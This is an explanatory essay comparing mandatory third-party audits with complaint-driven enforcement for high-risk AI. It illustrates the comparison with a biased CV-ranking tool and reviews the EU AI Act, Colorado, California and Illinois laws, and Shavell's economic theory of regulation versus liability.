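# Mandatory third-party audits or complaint-driven enforcement for high-risk AI

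## Certification before use and investigation after complaints

A high-risk application of AI is a use that a law singles out because errors can seriously harm people's health, safety, livelihood or rights. Common examples are hiring, lending, medical diagnosis and policing. One company may sell the same software to hundreds of employers, banks or hospitals, so a single fault can affect many people. Most of them never see the software and would not be able to evaluate it.

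Governments have two main ways to police high-risk AI systems. They can require a private auditor to examine a system before anyone uses it and at intervals afterwards, or they can let it onto the market unexamined and have a public regulator investigate once someone complains. The EU's AI Act relies more on checks before sale, though it often lets the maker do the checking, while US discrimination law relies more on complaints.

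People sometimes use "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably and sometimes as distinct terms, as Bogen observes in *Assessing AI* (2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology. The most settled definitions come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes voluntary technical standards. In ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an audit is a process of gathering information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the thing meets requirements set beforehand. The audit is third-party when the auditor is independent of the provider and has no interest in the thing as a user. Certification is the third party's formal statement that the product or organisation meets the requirements. In accreditation, an accreditation body attests that the auditor is competent and impartial. A provider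 that checks its own product is doing self-assessment, and ISO calls the resulting statement a declaration. Checks by a consultant under the provider's control are also self-assessment.

In complaint-driven enforcement, the regulator opens cases mostly after a complaint or a reported harm. In a proactive inspection, the regulator starts the check itself and chooses whom to examine at random or by estimated risk.

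### A CV-ranking tool goes to the auditor

Suppose a software company, the vendor, sells a tool that reads CVs and scores each one from 0 to 100. A large employer buys it to fill 100 trainee posts and receives 10,000 applications. The scale is realistic, since *Key findings*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), includes an example of an employer with about those numbers. Suppose also that 6,000 of the applicants are men and 4,000 are women, and that recruiters open only the 500 highest-scoring CVs.

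An unintended flaw makes the tool give less credit for part-time work than for full-time work, and more of the women have worked part-time. The top 500 includes 360 men and 140 women, which is 6% of the men and 3.5% of the women. The impact ratio for women, their selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, is therefore 0.58. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates.

Under mandatory certification, the vendor may not sell the tool until it holds a certificate, so it gets quotes from several accredited firms, then hires and pays one of them. Who hires the auditor matters a good deal. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades auditors by who controls and pays them. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by a second team inside the same company, then a separate organisation that the audited company pays. The highest is an auditor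 that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access. According to the paper, the audited company pays for most third-party audits of algorithms, as the vendor does in this example.

Accreditation bodies try to limit the conflict of interest. In India, for instance, NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) bars a body that certifies how a company manages its AI from also selling that company advice on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. This stops auditors from assessing their own advice, but the companies they audit still pay them.

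The auditor now examines the tool against the criteria in the law or standard. It might read the design documents, look at the training data, and run pairs of CVs through the tool that are identical except that one shows part-time work. How much it can do depends on its access to the model, which ranges from seeing only the output scores (black-box) to seeing the internal workings (white-box). It also depends on who does the measuring. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, separates generating facts from analysing evidence, and thinks they require quite different skills. An auditor generates facts by running thousands of CVs through the tool, and analyses evidence by assessing the vendor's own bias tests. In the second case, the auditor has to notice if the vendor's sample included hardly any part-time workers.

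The auditor then writes a report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists its contents as the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommendations. The paper is about companies that build the most capable general AI systems, but the list suits a CV tool just as well. For the CV tool, the auditor would record that it tested version 4.1 in March on English-language CVs for office jobs, report the impact ratio for each group, and give an opinion on whether the result meets the standard. Brundage and colleagues would let the company publish a shortened version while its board, and in some cases the regulator, receives the full text.

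If the standard requires a ratio of at least 0.8, the tool fails. The vendor gets no certificate and cannot sell the tool. The vendor can correct the weighting of part-time work and pay for another test. It can also try a different auditor in the hope of more lenient treatment, a practice known as auditor shopping. The auditor may also overlook the flaw and wrongly report that the tool complies, which is a false pass.

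After a certificate is issued, the auditor is supposed to return for repeat checks, which ISO calls surveillance. If the tool no longer meets the requirements, the issuing body can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

### What the certificate covers

Much AI certification examines how a company runs itself rather than a particular system. The main standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation handles its AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for the bodies that issue these certificates (ISO, 2025).

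The difference is easy to miss on a vendor's website. A vendor could hold a genuine management certificate because it has a bias policy, a responsible officer and a schedule of internal reviews, while its tool goes on marking down part-time work. An older standard for quality management, ISO 9001, raised the same confusion, and IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* addresses it directly: the standard sets requirements for an organisation's quality management system, "not for its products". (The IAF, or International Accreditation Forum, was the accreditors' world association until it closed at the start of 2026.)

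Management standards and laws on high-risk AI also have different aims. The EU Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* points out that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the EU law is about risks to individuals. A vendor's risk register might list "lawsuit over biased scores" and accurately rate it unlikely, but that would not help the women in the example. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Act accordingly treats ISO/IEC 42001 as out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires.

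An audit of the system covers only one version at one time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks" as a developer changes the software around a model or users change their habits. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation as well as the product. If the vendor releases version 4.2 in April, a buyer can learn little about it from the March test results. Applicants' protection in the meantime depends on whether the vendor has a working procedure for retesting.

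Self-assessment can cover the product, the procedures or both. Its advantage is that the vendor's engineers can open any file and know where the weak spots are. Bogen therefore treats it as useful for finding and managing risks, and for producing records that outsiders can check later. But it gives a sceptical outsider no reason to believe the result. Accreditors are blunter, as the title of IAF's *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017) suggests.

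### The same tool under complaints

Now suppose the law requires no audit. The vendor sells version 4.1 as soon as it is ready, the employer switches it on, and 9,500 people receive a rejection.

Nothing further happens unless one of the rejected women suspects the tool. She may know that software was involved, since the ICO found that this was usually obvious to candidates, but the employers it spoke to often gave only general information about the tools or pointed to another company's privacy policy. She does not know her score or anyone else's. Even a perfectly informed applicant would have a weak case. At equal rates of selection, the top 500 would have included 200 women instead of 140, so about 60 women lost a place because of the flaw. The other 3,800 would have been rejected anyway, and none of the rejected women can tell which group she belongs to.

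Suppose one woman complains anyway. In the United States, she would file a "charge" with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for discrimination at work. According to the EEOC's *What You Can Expect After You File a Charge*, the agency notifies the employer within 10 days and may offer both sides mediation, which usually takes less than three months when it succeeds. The agency closes the case early if the charge is late, if the law does not apply, or if it thinks it probably cannot determine whether anyone broke the law. The last ground is a problem for someone whose only evidence is a rejection email.

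If the case survives, the agency asks the employer for a written answer and then for evidence. According to EEOC's *What You Can Expect After a Charge is Filed*, it may request personnel policies, the files of the complainant and of other people, a visit to the premises, and interviews with staff. An employer that refuses can face a subpoena, a legally binding demand. This power is a real strength of the complaint route, because an investigator can use it to obtain the scores of all 10,000 applicants and calculate the 0.58 directly. But the average case lasted about 11 months in 2023, long enough for an employer that recruits every year to run most of another round with the same tool.

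When the agency finds reasonable cause to believe that discrimination occurred, it first tries to reach a settlement. If that fails, it can sue, and a court can order the employer to change the practice and to compensate or hire the people it wronged. If the agency finds no cause, or decides not to sue, the applicant receives a notice and has 90 days to bring her own lawsuit. Regulators in other fields can act without a court. The ICO, for example, can fine a company and order it to stop using personal data in a particular way.

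All of this assumes that the regulator will pursue the case. The flaw in the CV tool is an example of disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. According to Carrier Management (2025), an internal EEOC memo that year told staff to close pending charges that rested on disparate impact alone. The agency said it still accepts all charges. People whose cases it closes can sue on their own, but they have to find the money and statisticians that the agency would otherwise have supplied.

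### Where the designs differ

The clearest difference is timing. Certification can stop a flawed tool before it is used on any applicant, but it also delays every sound tool. A complaint comes after the harm, and the remedy may reach only the people who can show they were harmed.

The two systems also place their burdens on different people. The vendor pays for certification and passes on what it can to its customers. Much of the work is the same whatever the vendor's size, so the fee is a heavier burden for small vendors. Taxpayers fund the complaint system, but the complainant spends months on her case and may harm her reputation with future employers. Everyone the tool wrongly rejects is also harmed, though no budget accounts for this.

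The two approaches are harder to compare on information. At the outset, the vendor knows how the tool works, the employer knows whom it rejected, and the applicant knows almost nothing. Certification lets an outside auditor examine what the vendor knows, but usually in confidence, so the public receives a conclusion without the facts behind it and has to trust the auditor. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult. An investigation can examine the employer's records, which do not yet exist when an auditor certifies the tool before its first sale.

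An auditor who certifies a tool before use therefore misses problems that arise in use, such as an employer opening 500 CVs when the auditor assumed 2,000, an unusual pool of applicants, or a type of harm that the criteria did not cover. A regulator that relies on complaints misses harms that victims cannot perceive, which may be nearly all the harms a ranking tool causes.

According to ISO's vocabulary, a certificate does not by itself provide any legal guarantee. An auditor that issues a false pass may lose its accreditation or face a claim under its contract, but only if someone discovers the false pass. ISO does not certify anyone itself and directs complaints about a certificate to the body that issued it, so a complaint goes first to the body whose decision is in question. Under complaint-driven enforcement, the employer is responsible for the harm, and an applicant can go to court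 if the regulator drops her case, but no one is held responsible if no one ever opens a case.

The main argument for certification is that people may be unable to detect the harm a system does to them. Complaints will then reveal only a small and unrepresentative part of that harm, so someone with access to the system has to check for it. Brundage and colleagues add that, with private auditors, the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework", or on government alone to have the necessary expertise and agility.

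The case for complaint-driven enforcement is that it directs effort to places where there is some sign of harm in actual use, and that the investigator is independent of the company under investigation. Vendors don't have to pay for certificates their products don't need, and employers can't cite a certificate as proof that nothing is wrong. Complaints can also reveal problems that nobody thought to cover in a standard.

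### Combinations, and a regulator that does not wait

A government can require an audit before a system is used and still accept complaints afterwards, as New York City does under its law on hiring software. A published impact ratio can give rejected applicants evidence they would otherwise lack, and repeated complaints can give the auditor a reason to return early and perhaps suspend the certificate. However, a regulator short of staff might start dismissing complaints because the system is certified.

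Proactive inspection is a separate option in which the regulator picks a vendor, at random or because its tool ranks many people, and examines it without waiting for a complaint. The vendor neither chooses the inspector nor pays for the inspection, which earns the top grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale if the regulator can enforce its access. The distinction between proactive and reactive work is old in product safety, and the guide *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025) treats the two separately. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a toolkit for judging inspectorates whose criteria include whether most inspections are proactive and whether risk guides the choice of targets, including when inspectors respond to complaints.

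For *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited companies that make or supply hiring software, including software that scores CVs. From August 2023 to May 2024, its auditors read policies and design documents and interviewed technical staff. They covered the same topics at each company and gave each one a report with recommendations. The audits were voluntary and relied mainly on documents and interviews, so the ICO was mostly analysing the companies' own evidence. It calls the findings a "snapshot in time". A later ICO project, *Recruitment rewired*, drew on conversations with more than 30 employers who agreed to talk, and the ICO describes it as "not an audit or investigation". Companies with something to hide could have declined to take part in either project.

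An inspectorate with legal powers would not have that problem, though it would have to choose its targets, and most vendors would go years without a visit. The other two designs should still be judged against it, because a government that can make every vendor buy an audit could instead charge every vendor a levy and hire inspectors. Private certification therefore has to provide enough more coverage or expertise than inspectors would to make up for auditors' dependence on their clients. Waiting for complaints has to cost less than inspection or find harm better than a regulator choosing where to look.

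## What current laws require of auditors and regulators

The EU's AI Act would not require an outside audit of the CV tool. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the vendor would have to check that the tool complies with the law before selling it, but, as with most uses on the list, it would do the check itself. EU law does require an independent assessor for some biometric systems and for AI in many regulated products. It also gives public regulators wide powers over high-risk systems once they are on sale.

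The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended it in July 2026. The amendment postponed the duties on makers of high-risk systems, none of which applies yet, and adjusted the rules on who assesses what.

### Who assesses a system before sale

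Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that a system can count as high-risk for two reasons. Its use may be listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, policing, migration and the courts. Or it may be a product, or a safety component of one, for which an older EU safety law requires an outside assessor.

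The provider, meaning the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, makes the first decision alone on whether the high-risk rules apply. A system on the Annex III list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does a narrow procedural task and has no material influence on decisions. The provider must document that judgement and register the system in an EU database. The CV tool could hardly qualify for the exemption, since its scores determine which applications anyone reads.

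*Article 43* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, sets out the procedure for listed high-risk uses. For all of them except biometrics, the provider follows "internal control", which requires no outside review before sale. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and that its development process and monitoring plan match the AI system's technical documentation. It also checks that documentation against the Act's requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. It then signs a declaration of conformity and can start selling.

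Stricter rules apply to biometric systems, a category that covers remote identification, sorting people by biometric traits, and emotion recognition. A provider may use internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, or common specifications, which the Commission can issue as a substitute. Otherwise it must hire a notified body, an assessor designated by a member state. The provider may choose any notified body, which leaves room for auditor shopping. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions are to use the system, the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on the market, does the notified body's job instead.

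Because of this condition, compulsory outside checks on biometrics will shrink as the standards arrive. Most of the standards are unfinished, so if the rules applied today, a biometrics provider would need a notified body unless the Commission issued common specifications. Once the standards exist, the provider can follow them and assess itself. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out this effect in 2021, when the Act was still a draft.

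For AI in products, the sector's own law determines how the product is assessed. A company that makes diagnostic software follows the procedure in the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, and the assessor checks the AI Act's requirements at the same time. Some sector laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessor by following standards. The amended Article 43(3) keeps that option, but only for a manufacturer that has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Adding high-risk AI to a product does not in itself require the manufacturer to hire an outside assessor.

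The amendment also removed machinery from this arrangement. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Vehicles were already outside this arrangement, and Jacobs and colleagues found that no conformity assessment under the AI Act currently applies to them.

A notified body must be independent of the provider, must not sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement, and must have staff who understand the kind of AI it assesses. Under EU product law, each country has a single national accreditation body, which is a non-profit public authority. The amendment adds a list of codes that define what each notified body may assess, by use (such as emotion recognition) and by technology (such as systems that process text, or AI agents). Bodies that already assess products under sector laws can examine AI in those products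 if their independence and expertise have passed an earlier review, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

The notified body may examine the training and test data and run its own tests. If other means fail, it can demand access to the trained model.

The European Parliament and Council created another arrangement for systems under the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. If one of those systems needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body and can withdraw it if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the notified body directly. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, this ranks above letting clients freely choose their assessors but below the top grade. The arrangement will probably cover few systems.

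A provider that substantially modifies its system must repeat the assessment. If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The CV vendor would need a new assessment for version 4.2 only if the update was a substantial modification, and the vendor would also make that judgement.

Under Article 43, the Commission can also require assessment by notified bodies for hiring, credit and the other listed uses without a new act of Parliament. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity to do the assessments.

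### What regulators can do after sale

If one of the women whom the CV tool rejected lives in the EU and the new rules apply, she can start by asking the employer for an explanation. Article 86 of the amended Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, entitles her to learn what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. She might find out that her score was too low for a recruiter to open her CV, but not how the selection rates of men and women compared.

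She can also complain to the market surveillance authority. Article 85 gives this right to any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement, such as a trade union or a rival vendor. *EU AI Act Decoded*, by the law firm Steptoe, interprets the article as requiring no specific interest in the case. The Commission's practice may be narrower. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the AI Office's complaint form requires people to identify themselves so that the Office can assess their standing. The form covers only systems that the Office supervises, and complaints about others go to national authorities.

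The right to complain under Article 85 of the AI Act is easy to use but weak. The authority must take complaints into account in its market surveillance and handle them under its own procedures, but Article 85 sets no deadline and does not require it to open a case or tell the complainant what happened. By contrast, when a national regulator refers a case to the AI Office, the Office must tell it within four months whether it will act. Complainants keep any rights they have under discrimination or data protection law, and they may need them because a fine under the AI Act does not compensate them.

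The authority has much stronger powers than the complainant. The European Commission's *Article 74* gives it full access to a provider's documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets, where relevant to its task. It can obtain source code only if the code is necessary to assess conformity and tests based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. For the CV tool, the data and some test runs would probably be enough to find the penalty for part-time work. The regulator is not always a specialist in AI. Financial supervisors normally cover banks' lending systems, and data protection authorities usually cover police systems.

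The European Commission's *Article 79* requires authorities to evaluate an AI system if they have sufficient reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If an authority finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. It then notifies the other member states and the Commission, and if none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. The 15 days start only after the evaluation, for which Article 79 sets no time limit.

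The maximum fine for breaching a provider's or an employer's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized companies. A vendor with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. Notified bodies face the same maximum fines if they breach their own obligations. The maximum for misleading a notified body or a regulator is lower, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

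The AI Office can act on a complaint or on its own initiative for systems under its remit, which include AI built into very large online platforms and many systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff, and order a company to give access to a system and explain it. A company that resists may face a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The Office may also appoint independent auditors to help it monitor compliance, and it can recover its full enforcement costs from a company that broke the rules. These powers come close to those of the inspectorate described in the previous section, but they cover only part of the market.

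Regulators can still act against a company whose system has a certificate. Article 82 allows them to demand changes even to a system that complies with the Act, if it still presents a risk. Following harmonised standards gives a provider more legal protection than passing an audit, because a system that conforms to those standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements, and anyone who challenges it has to overcome that presumption.

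### The delay and the missing standards

The duties for uses listed in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products move from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the duties mainly because standards, national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were late. Companies therefore faced higher costs than the EU had expected, and keeping the original timetable would have put the rules' effective application at risk.

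European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, describes repeated delays to the standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The two European standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. One standard, on quality management systems, appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Without a detailed standard, an auditor can still check that a vendor has a procedure for testing bias. Deciding whether an impact ratio of 0.75 is acceptable is much harder when no standard gives a threshold, and two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions.

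The delay also creates an exemption that may long outlast it. If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. Suppose the CV vendor sells its first copy of version 4.1 in November 2027. It can go on selling identical copies for years without a conformity assessment, and a complaint that the tool breaches the high-risk rules would fail. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Vendors update software often, so many will lose the exemption quickly. But a vendor that knows its ranking method is flawed has a reason not to fix it, because a redesign could make the high-risk rules apply.

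Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment's changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only given itself more time. She objects that the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems. Most scholars who write about conformity assessment worry that the Act regulates and demands too little.

### Criticism of self-assessment and of paid assessors

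The case against self-assessment is partly about incentives and partly about the kind of judgement involved. A vendor checking its own CV tool has to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable, and the people harmed may never find out. A manufacturer checking its own toaster has a fairly clear question to answer, and a fire would expose its mistake. Smuha and Yeung argued in 2024 that the Act relies too heavily on product-safety methods to protect fundamental rights.

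Sending every system to a notified body would raise a different objection. Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have criticised the EU for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. The national accreditation body monitors these assessors, and they face fines under the Act, but the provider still chooses and pays them. The arrangement for law enforcement systems shows that the EU could have given the work to public authorities, at least where it thought the stakes were high enough.

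Jacobs and colleagues also criticize the product rules. AI in a product is high-risk only if the product already needed an outside assessor, and legislators often decided which products needed one with older dangers in mind. A product that was harmless before it contained AI can therefore stay outside the high-risk rules, whatever the AI does. All four authors write in their own names but work for Germany's national accreditation body, which has a professional interest in how the EU supervises assessors. Their criticism nonetheless follows from the legal text.

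No provider has yet had to put a system through the Act's procedures, so these critics have no results to cite and base their argument on incentives and on experience with other products.

### American states take different routes

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's high-risk rules. Congress had passed none of the bills for a national AI regime by early December 2026, and states had experimented on their own. New York City's law on hiring software goes furthest in combining private audits with complaints.

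Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, is the clearest example of enforcement by an attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. As enacted, it covered AI that makes or substantially influences important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. Developers and users had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law did not require an independent audit, but an employer using the CV tool would have had to assess the tool's impact every year, itself or through a contractor, and give rejected applicants reasons and a chance to appeal.

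Only the attorney general could enforce Colorado's AI Act. A rejected applicant could report the employer to the attorney general's office but could not sue under this law. The attorney general could demand to see a company's impact assessments. A company that had complied with the law was presumed to have taken reasonable care, so its paperwork gave it some legal protection even if no outsider had checked it. The law was contentious, and in 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026 to allow more negotiation.

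California has started with rules for AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 allows outside bodies called "independent verification organizations" to check whether an AI system or model complies with state law. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

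According to the governor's description, SB 813 makes verification available but does not require every company to buy it. A registry also provides less assurance than accreditation, because it shows buyers who is registered and which rules of conduct apply, but not whether an auditor is competent. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers with a certificate some protection against lawsuits over injury or property damage. That protection would have made a voluntary audit worth paying for, but also made a false pass much more valuable to a company. It does not appear in the governor's summary of the signed laws.

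The California laws could help someone audit a hiring tool, but the auditor would still need criteria for judging it. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that evaluations often don't measure what assessors intend, and that experts agree on little about the main risks. The EU has postponed its requirements partly because its standards were not ready. California is establishing a profession of auditors, although researchers have not yet worked out many of the tests they will need.

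### Separate rules for frontier developers

Some laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use those models. Among these laws, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act has the firmest audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed the act in July 2026, and it requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year, StateScoop reports.

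The law would do little for the rejected job applicants. The CV vendor is not a frontier developer, even if it built its tool on a frontier developer's model. A thorough audit of that developer could be favourable and still miss the penalty for part-time work, because the vendor added that penalty later.

The EU also has separate rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission alone enforces. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Act itself leaves the evaluation to the provider, though the Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. No harmonised standards exist for these models, and by October 2026 the Commission had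 not requested any. It points providers to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

The complaint route is also narrower. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is open to companies that build systems on someone else's model. The CV vendor could complain that its supplier had withheld technical information. A job applicant could not use this channel, though an employee of the model developer could report a breach anonymously through a separate tool. PPC Land notes that a vendor would have to sign its complaint and that the supplier could later read the file. A small company that depends on a single supplier might well decide not to complain.

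### The laws side by side

| Law | Scope | Who checks | When | Who pays for the check | Who can complain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, biometrics | Remote identification, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition | Notified body, or the provider if it fully applies standards or common specifications; a public authority if police, migration authorities or EU institutions will use the system | Before sale and after substantial changes, from 2 December 2027 | Provider | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach |
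| EU AI Act, other listed uses | Hiring, education, credit, policing and others | Provider | Before sale and after substantial changes, from 2 December 2027 | Provider | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach |
| EU AI Act, regulated products | Medical devices, toys and others whose sector law requires outside assessment | Notified body, or the manufacturer where sector law allows and it applies all relevant standards | Before sale and after substantial changes, from 2 August 2028 | Manufacturer | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach |
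| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models that other companies can build on | Provider; the Commission can also evaluate | Duties began in August 2025 | Provider, for its own evaluations | Companies that build on the model; insiders can report anonymously |
| Colorado SB 24-205, as enacted in 2024 | Important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters | The company using the system, or its contractor; the attorney general enforces | Yearly and after substantial changes | The company using the system | Consumers, to the attorney general; no right to sue under this law |
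| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI systems and models | Independent verification organisations and registered auditors | Signed 9 September 2026; no audit schedule in the governor's summary | No rule in the governor's summary | No route in the governor's summary |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Major frontier developers | Independent third-party auditor | Every year | Presumably the developer, which has the duty | No route in StateScoop's account |

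## The economic theory of checking before and punishing after

In the standard economic account, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School (1984) compares regulation, which tells people in advance what precautions to take, with liability, which makes them pay for harm they have caused. He argues that the better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

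A mandatory audit is one way to enforce regulation. Complaint-driven enforcement works much like liability, since a company usually pays only if someone comes forward after the harm. The main difference is that a public regulator may bring the case and the state may keep the money.

### Shavell's model

Shavell (1983) models the comparison mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A company spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar reduces it less than the one before. An accident causes harm h, which differs between companies. Society does best when each company minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm.

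Under liability, a company instead minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the chance that someone sues after an accident and y is the company's assets. It ignores any harm it does not expect to pay for, so it takes too little care if victims might not sue or if the harm could exceed its assets. But it knows its own risk, so more dangerous companies take more care, at least until the harm exceeds their assets.

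A regulator in this model cannot see each company's h, so it sets one standard for everyone. The best single standard suits a company of average risk, so safer companies have to spend too much and more dangerous ones spend too little.

Shavell illustrates this with companies that could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. Care is cheap and effective in his example, and the best uniform standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on it. Liability alone does better than that standard if companies have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time. It also does better if companies have $70,000 and victims sue 65% of the time, but the standard does better at $60,000 and 50%.

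Using a standard and liability together is often best, and the standard can then be lower. In the $80,000 case, the best standard falls to $70 and affects only companies that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because the threat of lawsuits makes the others spend more anyway. In the $60,000 case, liability is too weak to add anything, and the best standard is still $86.12.

Combining checks before harm with punishment after it depends on companies remaining liable even when they have met the standard. Shavell describes this as the general legal principle. Colorado's 2024 AI law weakened it by presuming that a company that complied had taken reasonable care. In Shavell's model, a government that offers such protection needs a stricter standard, because companies have less reason to do more than the minimum.

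### The four conditions applied to AI

A vendor normally knows more about its own product than a regulator does, which favours liability. But the vendor of the CV tool did not know that the tool marked down part-time work. Shavell extends his model to cases where the regulator knows something about the risk that companies do not, and finds that regulation does better when companies underestimate the danger. An auditor that has examined fifty CV tools might know that this flaw is common, while each vendor has seen only its own tool.

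Auditors can still miss harms that appear only in use, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated checks cannot reliably anticipate them. That is a good reason to keep some remedy after harm, but the paper also notes that people harmed by AI have trouble getting evidence. The EU never adopted its proposed AI Liability Directive, which acknowledged this problem.

A large bank can probably compensate the people its lending software wrongly rejects, but a start-up that sells hiring software to hundreds of employers could easily cause more harm than it can pay for. A legislature could make the richer company that supplies the underlying AI model liable instead. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses such a rule for suppliers that charge by the amount of text their models process. The supplier might raise its fees to cover the liability. Victims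 might then find it easier to collect compensation, but no company would invest more in safety.

The strongest argument for checking before use is that the company may otherwise escape a lawsuit. Shavell observes that victims may be unable to trace a harm to its source, or may each lose too little to make a case worthwhile. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) also notes that AI's harms can go unnoticed and be hard to measure, and compares them to public health risks. The women who lost a place because of the CV tool's flaw cannot tell that it affected them, but someone arrested after a false face match knows at once that something has gone wrong. Complaints should therefore work better for some policing tools than for hiring or credit tools.

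Polinsky and Shavell (2005) argue in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that private lawsuits make good use of victims' knowledge when victims know who injured them, while public enforcement is often better when finding the offender takes effort. This supports having a public regulator, but a regulator that waits for complaints still relies on what victims know.

Administrative costs favour punishing after harm over checking beforehand. The legal system spends money on liability only when harm occurs, while regulation also requires spending on companies that would never have hurt anyone. Shavell left these costs out of his formal model and called the omission important. They could be decisive for AI, because a universal audit rule means paying to audit every sound system as well as every faulty one.

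### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists draw a similar contrast between "police patrol" and "fire alarm" oversight, terms Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz introduced in 1984 to describe how the US Congress supervises government agencies. In police patrol oversight, Congress looks for problems itself, for example by reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In fire alarm oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups access to information and the right to challenge decisions, then waits to hear from them. Audits and proactive inspections correspond to police patrols, and complaint systems correspond to fire alarms.

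McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators prefer alarms, meaning oversight triggered by complaints, as Magazinnik explains in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Other people spend the time and money on monitoring, and legislators can concentrate on the problems voters care about. The theory concerns what suits politicians, which may not be what people harmed by an AI system need.

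*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) models when an overseer can learn from an alarm. An informed person sends a message, which may be a lie, and the overseer decides whether to believe it. Four things make the message more useful: a penalty for lying, an observable action that takes the sender money or effort, shared interests between sender and overseer, and a chance that someone else will verify the message. If all four are missing, the overseer learns nothing.

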